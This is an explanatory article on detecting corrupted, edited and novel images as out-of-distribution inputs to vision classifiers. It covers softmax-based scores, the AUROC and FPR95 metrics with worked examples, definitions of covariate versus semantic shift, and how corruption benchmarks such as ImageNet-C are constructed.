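# Detecting corrupted and edited images as distribution shift in vision classifiers

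## Image classifiers, unfamiliar images and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "horse". Engineers make one by training a neural network on labelled photographs, and it works best on new photographs that resemble those. Many photographs in practice differ from the training set because of rain on the lens, detail lost to compression, a dermatologist's ink mark beside a mole, or edits to the file. The object can still belong to a class on the list even when the picture looks unlike anything in the training set. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to flag unfamiliar inputs, including altered photographs, so that a system can withhold its answer or pass the image to a person.

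### From pixels to a label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer. The feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which training has shaped to help tell the classes apart. The classification layer then computes one number per class, a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) writes as $\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, with $\mathbf{z}$ for the features, $\mathbf{W}$ for the weights and $\mathbf{b}$ for the constants. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

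$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a sharp photograph of a dog a logit of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "horse". The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier returns "dog", the label with the highest probability.

The sum in the formula covers only the listed classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and there is no entry for "none of these". The softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so values of −4, −6 and −7 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. An image that matches all three classes badly can therefore get a probability of 84% for "dog", just like an image that matches "dog" well.

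Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise behind this design the closed set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane, which such a model may confidently label as a cat or a dog if the picture contains the features that separate the two. A blurred dog is a milder case because the correct class is one the model can choose, but the label alone still doesn't show that anything was wrong with the picture.

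### Scores, thresholds and the maximum softmax probability

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and the same classes as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source, but how different they must be is a matter of convention, so the term has a definite meaning only for a named benchmark. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, reserve the term for classes absent from training (semantic novelty). They count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class. For Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, a change in appearance (covariate shift) is enough. They count a photograph of a skin lesion with ink on it as out-of-distribution, although the lesion belongs to a known class. They also argue that nobody can fix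 an absolute boundary in advance, since that would presuppose a perfect detector.

A detector computes a single number for each image, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. From here on, a high score means that the image looks in-distribution, so the detector accepts images at or above the threshold and flags those below it. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, lists their practical advantages: they fit into existing systems, work with many network designs and require no new training. At least in simple cases, they also don't change the labels the classifier assigns.

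The oldest common score of this kind, and still the usual baseline, is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed taking the largest of the softmax probabilities as the score:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

For the sharp dog above, the score is 0.84. The classifier has already computed it, so detection costs almost nothing extra.

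A classifier's top probability can overstate the chance that its label is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it averaged 80% for the images their classifier got wrong. Their proposal to use this score for detection relies only on a weaker claim, that wrong and unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than correctly labelled ordinary ones, even if both score high. Nine years later Li and colleagues, severe critics of the whole approach, still called the score highly competitive.

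### AUROC by hand

When only the order of the scores matters, the standard measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of images that should be accepted and are against the share that should be rejected but are accepted, as the threshold varies. The area is the chance that a random image that should be accepted scores higher than a random image that should be rejected.

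In an example test, the detector should accept four clean images, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and reject four altered ones, which score 0.75, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each clean image with each altered image gives 16 pairs.

| Clean image's score | Altered images it outscores | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
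| 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |

The clean image scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 13/16, or 81.25%. A tie would count as half a pair. Perfect separation would give 100%, and random guessing would give about 50%. The clean image scores lower in the other three pairs because one clean image has a low score and one altered image has a high one. Such overlap is common. Valdenegro-Toro shows it with a digit classifier tested on pictures of clothing, which labels some of the clothing with very high confidence and some genuine digits with low confidence.

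In the noise experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90%, even though the classifier's average top probability on pure static was 91%. That confidence is absurdly high for static, but most real digits scored higher still.

AUROC does not measure how far apart the scores are. Dividing all eight scores in the example by 100 leaves it at 81.25%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with simulated detectors that all had perfect AUROC. One left a wide gap between the two groups of scores, so many thresholds would separate them. In another, the groups almost touched, so a slightly misplaced threshold would have caused errors.

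### FPR95 and FPR99

A working system needs a single threshold, which AUROC does not provide. The usual companion to AUROC is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts at least 95% of the images it should accept, and FPR95 is the share of images it should reject but accepts at that threshold. Lower is better. In the example, accepting at least 95% of four clean images means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 0.4. The altered images with scores of 0.75 and 0.5 are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%.

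A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied ODIN, a post-hoc detector derived from the maximum softmax probability, to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. At that threshold, it missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. It missed 50.9% of the images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, even though its AUROC there was 89.9%.

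The same experiment set its threshold in a sound way, using only in-distribution images, so one threshold served for every unfamiliar dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the common benchmark practice of setting a new threshold for each pair of datasets, because nobody running a real system knows which unfamiliar images will arrive.

FPR99 is stricter than FPR95 because the threshold must accept 99% of the images that should be accepted. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) proposed reporting it because throwing away 5% of good items is typically unacceptable in practice. The paper's dataset holds 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, falling through an industrial sorting machine. Averaged over all the paper's tests, two post-hoc detectors, OpenMax and KNN, have nearly equal AUROC (91.3% and 91.8%) and similar FPR95 (32.0% and 29.1%). At the FPR99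 threshold, OpenMax accepts 71.4% of the images it should reject, while KNN accepts 49.4%.

FPR99 needs a large test set. With 1,000 clean images, only the ten lowest scores fall below the threshold, so a few odd photographs among them can move the threshold a lot. Few commonly used datasets are large enough to make FPR99 reliable, and most published results go no higher than FPR95.

### Which group is "positive"?

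The meaning of "false positive" depends on which group of images counts as positive, and researchers disagree on this. From here on, the images to be accepted are positive, so FPR95 is the share of the images to be rejected that the detector wrongly accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. *MorphSNN* (2026) uses the reverse, in which FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the out-of-distribution ones. The OpenOOD benchmark treated in-distribution images as positive in 2022 but treats out-of-distribution images as positive in version 1.5.

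The two definitions of FPR95 can give different results, although both give 50% in the worked example. Suppose the altered image at 0.75 had scored 0.95 instead. The threshold that accepts all four clean images would still be 0.4, two altered images would still pass, and FPR95 as defined here would stay at 50%. Under the reverse definition, the detector would have to catch the image at 0.95, which means flagging everything up to that score, including all four clean images, so the figure would rise to 100%. AUROC would fall to 11/16, or 68.75%, under either convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

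*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another yet switch between the two versions without saying so, so readers comparing FPR95 figures from different papers have to check the definition each time. Sometimes the figures can be converted. The 50.9% of house numbers that ODIN missed appears in the original table as a false *negative* rate, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count out-of-distribution images as positive. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of out-of-distribution images caught when 5% of in-distribution images raise a false alarm. Subtracting that share from 100% gives FPR95 as defined here. A high score marks an image as out-of-distribution in OpenOOD v1.5 but as in-distribution in the work of Anthony and colleagues.

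### Naming the object and raising a flag

Blurring the earlier photograph of the dog might lower the logits to 2.5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "horse", which gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The classifier is robust to this blur because it still predicts "dog". But the maximum softmax probability has dropped from 0.84 to 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 flags the image. Robustness and detection can therefore both succeed on the same image. They can also both fail, for example when a heavier blur makes the classifier predict "cat" with probability 0.9.

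*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) observes that engineers often prefer robustness because a robust system keeps working with little disruption. But raising a warning may be easier than classifying the image correctly, and a classifier cannot give a correct class for an object whose class is not on its list.

Robustness can make detection harder. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an example in speech recognition, with a network that labelled the individual sounds in a recording. Its error rate was 29.7% on ordinary test data and averaged 30.4% on recordings distorted by realistic background noise. Because the noise barely affected the network's performance, its softmax probabilities were a weak signal of distortion. For noise recorded in a restaurant, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of only 68%, while a separate module they had trained to detect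 artificial hiss and rumble reached 95% on the same recordings. The distortion was easy to detect, but not with a score that mainly reflects the classifier's uncertainty.

AUROC does not measure whether the classifier's labels are correct, as *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out. In the worked example, a classifier could score 81.25% whether it labels all four altered images correctly or gets all four wrong.

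## Changed appearance versus new classes

For a classifier of cats and dogs, a blurred dog is a covariate shift and an airplane is a semantic shift (also called semantic novelty). The distinction is much harder to apply to a dog obscured by heavy static, a dog with a picture of a cat stuck on it, or an ink mark on a machine part.

### The definitions

Both definitions start from the joint distribution $P(x, y)$, the probability of meeting a picture $x$ together with a label $y$. It is the product of two factors:

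$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The factor $P(x)$ describes which pictures turn up and how often. The factor $P(y \mid x)$ describes which label is right for a given picture, so $P(\text{dog} \mid x)$ is close to 1 for a clear photograph of a dog. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable, here the picture. A covariate shift changes $P(x)$ alone:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

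The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the classes are still cat and dog.

For semantic novelty, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compare the lists of classes. The shift is semantic when the training classes and the test classes have no member in common:

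$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

Other papers define semantic shift as the mirror image of covariate shift, so that $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* has this version in the set-up of its first experiments, and Anthony and colleagues have a softer one in which $P(x)$ stays approximately the same. It is tidy, but it does not describe pictures of new classes. The distribution of pictures depends on the classes they show:

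$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

If half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, $P(x)$ is an equal mixture of cat pictures and dog pictures. In a test set of airplanes, $P(x)$ is the distribution of airplane pictures, which the training mixture would almost never produce. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that in general a shift in $P(y)$ also shifts $P(x)$. $P(x)$ could stay the same while $P(y \mid x)$ changed only if the same pictures got new labels, as happens when somebody redraws the class boundaries. The definition that uses separate lists of classes avoids this problem.

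### Two axes

New classes often arrive in unfamiliar conditions, so a picture can show both shifts at once. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* therefore treats them as two independent axes. In its model, a hidden variable $z$ stands for everything about the scene and generates both the picture and a set of attributes:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad y^i \sim p(y^i \mid z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z)$$

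An image attribute $y^i$ can be as simple as a colour or as specific as the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the image's category, while the covariate attributes, $Y_C$, can vary without changing it. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $Y_S$ between training and test, and a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of $Y_C$.

The paper uses the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a new class, while driving at night changes the appearance of the images. Together, these two kinds of change give four cases: a car by day, a car at night, a bicycle by day and a bicycle at night.

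| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | A car by day (no shift) | A car at night (covariate shift) |
| **New class** | A bicycle by day (semantic shift) | A bicycle at night (both shifts) |

Benchmarks for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fit the same grid. The corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C and the drawings, paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R belong with the car at night. Photographs of new classes that researchers pick from the larger ImageNet-21K belong with the bicycle by day. Photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, differ from ImageNet in both content and style, so they belong with the bicycle at night. A detector that catches them may be reacting to either difference.

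The semantic axis needs the restriction that the test classes be absent from training. Without it, a test set with nine cars for every truck would count as a semantic shift from a training set with equal numbers, because the distribution of $Y_S$ changes even though no new class has appeared. The paper presents its scheme as one useful framing among several and does not claim that it is the best.

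### Which attributes fix the category?

Whether an attribute belongs to $Y_S$ or $Y_C$ depends on the task, not the picture. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, use the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The bed makes the picture anomalous if the task is to name the kind of scene, but if the task is to name the foreground object, the odd surroundings should not affect the answer. They conclude that out-of-distribution detection has no clear meaning without a specified task.

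Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, give this idea a geometric form. In the simplest version, each input is a list of numbers, and the inputs of class $i$ scatter around a centre $\mu_i$. The semantic difference space contains every direction that one can build from the differences between the centres:

$$S = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

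The directions at right angles to all of these make up the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a linear classifier has no weight on the covariate directions after training, so moving an input any distance along them doesn't change its logits.

They tested this on artificial data with four coordinates. The four training classes were centred at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two coordinates distinguished them. One unfamiliar group was centred at (2, 2, −2, −2), about 5.7 standard deviations from the nearest class, entirely in the last two coordinates. The maximum softmax probability separated this group from the nearest class with an AUROC of 50.5%, about chance level. The AUROC rose to 78.4% for another group, centred at (0, 2, 2, 2), which was only 2 standard deviations away but differed in the first coordinate.

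The same team then trained two classifiers on the same pictures from DomainNet, a collection that labels each picture by object and by style, such as painting or clip art. One classifier was trained to identify 300 kinds of object and the other to identify five styles. Both were tested on new kinds of object in familiar styles, which were a semantic shift for the object classifier and a covariate shift for the style classifier. The maximum softmax probability detected the new objects with an AUROC of 75.1% for the object classifier and 51.4% for the style classifier.

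The reverse test fit the theory less closely, since the object classifier should not detect a new style. It scored only 53.0% at detecting clip art, but 80.4% at detecting quick line drawings. It classified 61.7% of the clip art correctly but only 14.5% of the line drawings, so the drawings had evidently disturbed the features it needed to recognise objects. Trained networks respond to some differences that their task does not require them to use. The semantic difference space describes which differences are relevant to a task, so it only roughly predicts how a real detector behaves.

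*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the shifts by the pixels, using a low-pass filter that keeps the broad areas of light and colour in a picture and removes the fine detail. A semantic shift is then a change in the distribution of the broad areas, while the detail that accompanies them stays about the same. A covariate shift is a change in the accompanying detail, while the broad areas stay the same. This definition requires no list of classes, and it suits noise and blur, which mostly affect detail.

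Treating changes to broad areas as semantic and changes to fine detail as covariate gives the wrong answer in other cases. A street photograph taken at night is darker across broad areas, so a car in it would count as a semantic shift, although its class has not changed. A hairline scratch on a metal part changes only fine detail, so it would count as a covariate shift, even for a classifier built to detect scratches.

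### When nobody can name the object

The equation for covariate shift requires $P(y \mid x)$ to be the same in training and test, but a distribution determines $P(y \mid x)$ only for pictures it can produce. This is a problem when an alteration produces pictures unlike any in the training set. Suppose a set $Z$ of snowy photographs has probability zero in training and positive probability in the test. Any values of $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ on $Z$ are then consistent with the training distribution, so the comparison with the test distribution has no definite result. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states this objection formally. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) repeats it and adds that the missing values cannot be estimated, because the training source never produces examples from $Z$.

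The objection applies to definitions in current use. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) requires that a covariate shift place test images in regions with no training images and leave the conditional distribution of labels unchanged. Nobody can determine from the training distribution alone whether both conditions hold.

The natural repair is to take the labels from outside the data. A person who knows what "dog" means can name the dog in a snowy photograph, whether or not the training set had snow in it. "The label stays the same" then means that a competent judge, following the rules of the task, would give the altered picture the same label as the original. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that covariate shift is the natural assumption where $x$ causes $y$, and labelling by eye fits that description because the annotator chooses the label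 by looking at the picture.

This repair also fails under strong noise. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and static is added to a photograph of a dog until no trace of the dog remains. The judge can only give each class a probability of 1/10, whereas "dog" had a probability close to 1 for the clear photograph. This is not a covariate shift, because $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, and it is hard to call it a semantic shift, because no new class has appeared. A test set that copies its labels from the clean originals will still list the picture as a dog.

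The loss is gradual, so it is hard to say where covariate shift ends. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured it with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of corruption. They rated each picture's visual change on a scale from 0 (the original) to 1 (no visual information left). Participants saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, then quickly. The turning point varied with the kind of corruption and was about 0.8 for noise.

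*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses human judgements of this sort to set requirements for vision software. When software recognises cars under a change of brightness, its accuracy should not drop until the visual change exceeds 0.8, and it should keep the labels it gave before the change until the visual change exceeds 0.86. Both thresholds apply only to this task and alteration, and other alterations have their own.

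An image can also retain information about an object that people struggle to recognise. Above 0.8, where the participants' accuracy was falling fast, Shen and colleagues found that the most robust networks could still recognise objects in the noise reasonably well. The participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, and people with more time might have done better. A claim that nobody can name the object therefore applies only to a particular group of judges under particular conditions.

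### Scribbles and stickers

A scribble across a dog's back changes the photograph's appearance but not its label. If the scribble covers the whole dog, the judge can't identify the animal, as with the static, but can accurately describe the picture as "a scribble". If the task permits answers from outside the list, that is a new class and the shift is semantic, but if the task requires one of the listed animals, no label is defensible. The size of a scribble is a poor guide to whether the original label still applies, because a small mark over the one feature that separates two species can make the animal harder to identify than a large mark in the background.

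A sticker is harder to classify when it shows another of the classifier's classes. Suppose somebody puts a sticker of a cat on a photograph of a dog, and both animals are among those classes. ImageNet-R labels a painting with the class it depicts, so under its conventions a printed cat counts as a cat. The photograph now contains two known classes, but the classifier can return only one label.

For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville go by the foreground object, but that rule does not settle this case because the sticker is in front of the dog. If annotators are told to name the animal that was in front of the camera, the answer is still "dog" and the sticker is a covariate shift. If they are told to name the most prominent animal, a large sticker changes the answer to "cat". The label then changes without a new class being introduced, which neither definition covers. Ahmed and Courville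 discuss a related case, in which a classifier of lions and tigers is shown a liger, a hybrid of the two. They think the classifier should split its prediction evenly between the two labels.

### A cat among dogs and vehicles

It can also be unclear whether an image belongs to a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier trained on only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", and ask whether a cat is out-of-distribution. "Cat" is not a training label, so by the definition the shift is semantic. But the only animals in the training set were dogs, so the data fit both the rule "dog or vehicle" and the rule "animal or vehicle". If the classifier learned the broader rule, a cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal rather than a new class, which they call a semantically-grounded covariate shift.

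Long and colleagues' geometry raises the same doubt. Two classes leave only one semantic direction, the line between the vehicle centre and the dog centre, and most of the difference between a cat and a dog probably does not lie along it. Long and colleagues apply this reasoning to dog breeds. ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog classes, so a classifier trained on it must use features such as ears and coats, and an unseen breed is a fair test of new-class detection. CIFAR-10 has a single class for all dogs, so a detector built on a classifier trained on it cannot be expected to flag a new breed, and they consider it inappropriate to count one as out-of-distribution.

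That advice is sensible for building a fair benchmark, but it doesn't help the owner of a system decide what to require of it. Someone who needs to count dogs needs to know when an image shows a cat, whatever the classifier happened to learn. Whether the cat is a new class depends on the system's purpose, while the rule the classifier learned affects whether a detector built on it has much chance of detecting the cat.

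Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky avoided such cases when they built their own test set of new classes for ImageNet-1K. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific, and widened each known class as far as possible without including another known class. In the toy example, "dog" would widen to "animal", and the cat would drop out of the test. They also removed candidates with overlapping meanings, such as "frozen dessert", whose pictures can show the known class "ice cream". They had to inspect some pairs by eye. A violin and a viola are almost impossible to tell apart unless they lie side by side, and nearly every picture filed under "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. After 20 hours of choosing classes and a six-hour final review, 637 classes remained.

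### Ink on skin and ink on metal

Within a single study, the same alteration can count as a change in appearance (covariate shift) or as a new class. Anthony and colleagues compared how well detectors notice marks of different colours, using photographs of skin lesions and factory products. Their skin classifier decides whether a lesion is malignant or benign. Dermatologists' ink beside a lesion doesn't change whether it is malignant, so the 2,358 inked photographs count as a covariate shift.

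The factory pictures come from MVTec-AD, a dataset for industrial inspection. The classifier for metal nuts has four classes: no defect, bent, flipped and scratched. None of them describes an ink mark, so the study lists the 16 inked nuts as a semantic shift, noting that the defect is new. It treats 18 inked pills the same way, although the pill classifier already has a class called "contamination". If ink counts as a contaminant, the inked pills arguably show a known class in an unfamiliar form.

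The survey by Yang and colleagues instead treats MVTec-AD as a case of changed appearance. It calls the dataset the most popular benchmark for sensory anomaly detection, a task in which $P(x)$ changes but $P(y)$ does not, and there is no semantic shift. In this task, the normal products form a single group and the detector looks for differences on their surface, so a nut marked with ink is still a nut. Anthony and colleagues use the defects themselves as classes, so the same nut has a defect outside the known classes. Each classification of these photographs is correct for its own task.

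Papers disagree on whether a detector should flag altered pictures of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts them as in-distribution, while Anthony and colleagues do not. In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023), Kaur, Ji and colleagues also judge an input by its meaning.

### A distinction relative to a task

In each of these pairs the picture is the same and only the task differs:

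| Picture | Task | Right answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of an unseen breed | Name the kind of animal | Dog | Covariate |
| Dog of an unseen breed | Name the breed | Not on the list | Semantic |
| Cat | Animal or vehicle? | Animal | Covariate |
| Cat | Dog or vehicle? | Not on the list | Semantic |
| Inked metal nut | Name the product | Nut | Covariate |
| Inked metal nut | Name the defect | Not on the list | Semantic |

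Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on the task, not on the pixels. A task here means a list of classes and a rule for choosing among them, and the rule must cover awkward cases such as stickers. The distinction works in hard cases too when it is based on the correct answer for the altered image. The shift is covariate if that answer is the same as before the alteration, and semantic if it is a class outside the list.

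Definitions based on spatial frequencies fail, as do definitions that try to infer the correct label for unfamiliar images from the training distribution. Some altered images also fit neither category, changed appearance or new class. A large cat sticker can change the correct label from one known class to another, and heavy static can leave an image with no correct label. A test set that copies its labels from the clean originals counts both cases as covariate shift, so its most heavily altered images may include some whose official label no judge could defend.

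## How altered test images are made

Researchers usually make altered test images by running a program over an ordinary test set. They choose the type and strength of the alteration and decide what happens to the original label.

### Corruptions and their severity

A corruption is a change that degrades a whole image, such as noise, blur, snow or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collection, ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 types of corruption in four categories to ImageNet's validation photographs.

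| Category | Types | Everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Enlarging a small picture, compression |

Several of these are simple operations on pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel:

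$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Fog takes more work because an algorithm has to draw a different random cloud over each photograph.

Each type has five severities, so there are 75 altered versions of each photograph. For Gaussian noise, a higher severity means a larger $\sigma$. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. At the mildest severities, a detector might be reacting partly to the compression damage.

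The labels come straight from the clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the classifier's average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $c(x)$ is the corrupted photograph and $y$ is the label of the original. The formula doesn't account for whether a person could still see $y$ in $c(x)$. Their creators describe the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically.

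The severity numbers are not a common unit. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, even when both have the same number. To compare types, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, after adding up the error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

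ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has a corruption error of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass, so it makes a little over half as many mistakes as AlexNet on the first and nearly as many on the second. Measuring errors relative to AlexNet's allows a fairer comparison of classifiers across corruption types, but it doesn't measure how easily a detector can notice each corruption.

The steps between severity levels are also unequal. *iSight* (2026), a study of software that analyzes microscope images of stained tissue, gives its settings in full. Its salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, affecting 1%, 2%, 5% and 8% of the image at its four levels. If a detector's AUROC rises steeply between levels 2 and 3, the reason may only be the larger increase in noise.

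CIFAR-10-C applies the same family of corruptions to the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. It needs little compute, so it is convenient for quick experiments. But *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, warned that robustness on such small images did not predict robustness on larger ones. That finding concerns classification, but it is also a reason for caution about applying detection results from CIFAR-10-C to full-size photographs.

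Synthetic fog also differs from real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared synthetic and real corruptions for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Models that did well on synthetic corruptions tended to do well on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in adverse conditions. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. These results support using synthetic corruptions to rank models, but they don't show whether a detector would give real and synthetic fog similar scores, since a detector could pick up regularities in how the program generates fog.

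### Familiar damage in web photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test whether classifiers still work on corrupted images, and other researchers later used it to test detectors. Both uses require corruptions that are new to the classifier, so Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to train on clean images. They also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) for adjusting a method before testing it on the main set.

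The premise is weaker for models trained on pictures collected from the web, because a blurred photograph that is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ImageNet can be routine for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge web collection, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures much like the artificial ones. They also measured FID, a distance between image collections in a neural network's feature space. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their own set of stranger alterations, LAION-C. No particular FID marks the point where a collection becomes out-of-distribution, so the comparison shows only that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is.

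### Distorted images in early detection research

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, which introduced the maximum softmax probability baseline, also used distorted images, but for training. Its "abnormality module" is a small network attached to a trained classifier. A decoder first learns to reconstruct the input from the classifier's features. The module then learns to distinguish clean inputs from distorted ones using those features and the quality of the reconstruction.

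For handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the distorted examples by blurring training images, rotating them or adding Gaussian noise. They tested the module on characters from other alphabets, letters in various typefaces, greyscale photographs and pure noise. Average AUROC rose from 93% with the maximum softmax probability to 100% with the module. Training on distorted digits therefore helped the module recognise other kinds of unfamiliar images, but the experiment did not measure how well it would detect a blurred digit.

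Damaged pictures had a similar supporting part in Outlier Exposure, a training method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed. The method shows the classifier a large collection of unrelated images and trains it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. A number, $\lambda$, sets how much this extra training counts. To choose it without looking at the final test data, they made a separate set of unfamiliar images, partly from uniform noise and partly by altering in-distribution pictures:

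- Averages combine two pictures pixel by pixel. For pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, so the geometric version comes out darker.
- Jigsaws cut a picture into 16 equal patches and shuffle them.
- Speckle noise adds larger random changes to brighter pixels.
- "RGB ghosting" shifts and reorders the red, green and blue channels.
- Inversion reverses some or all of the colour channels.

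The reported results came from other images, including textures, scenes, house numbers and artificial blobs, so they are not evidence that Outlier Exposure detects speckled or colour-shifted photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using noisy versions of ordinary images as the training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. A similar approach had worked better in the digit experiment, perhaps because digits are so simple. The researchers report the failure specifically for complex training images.

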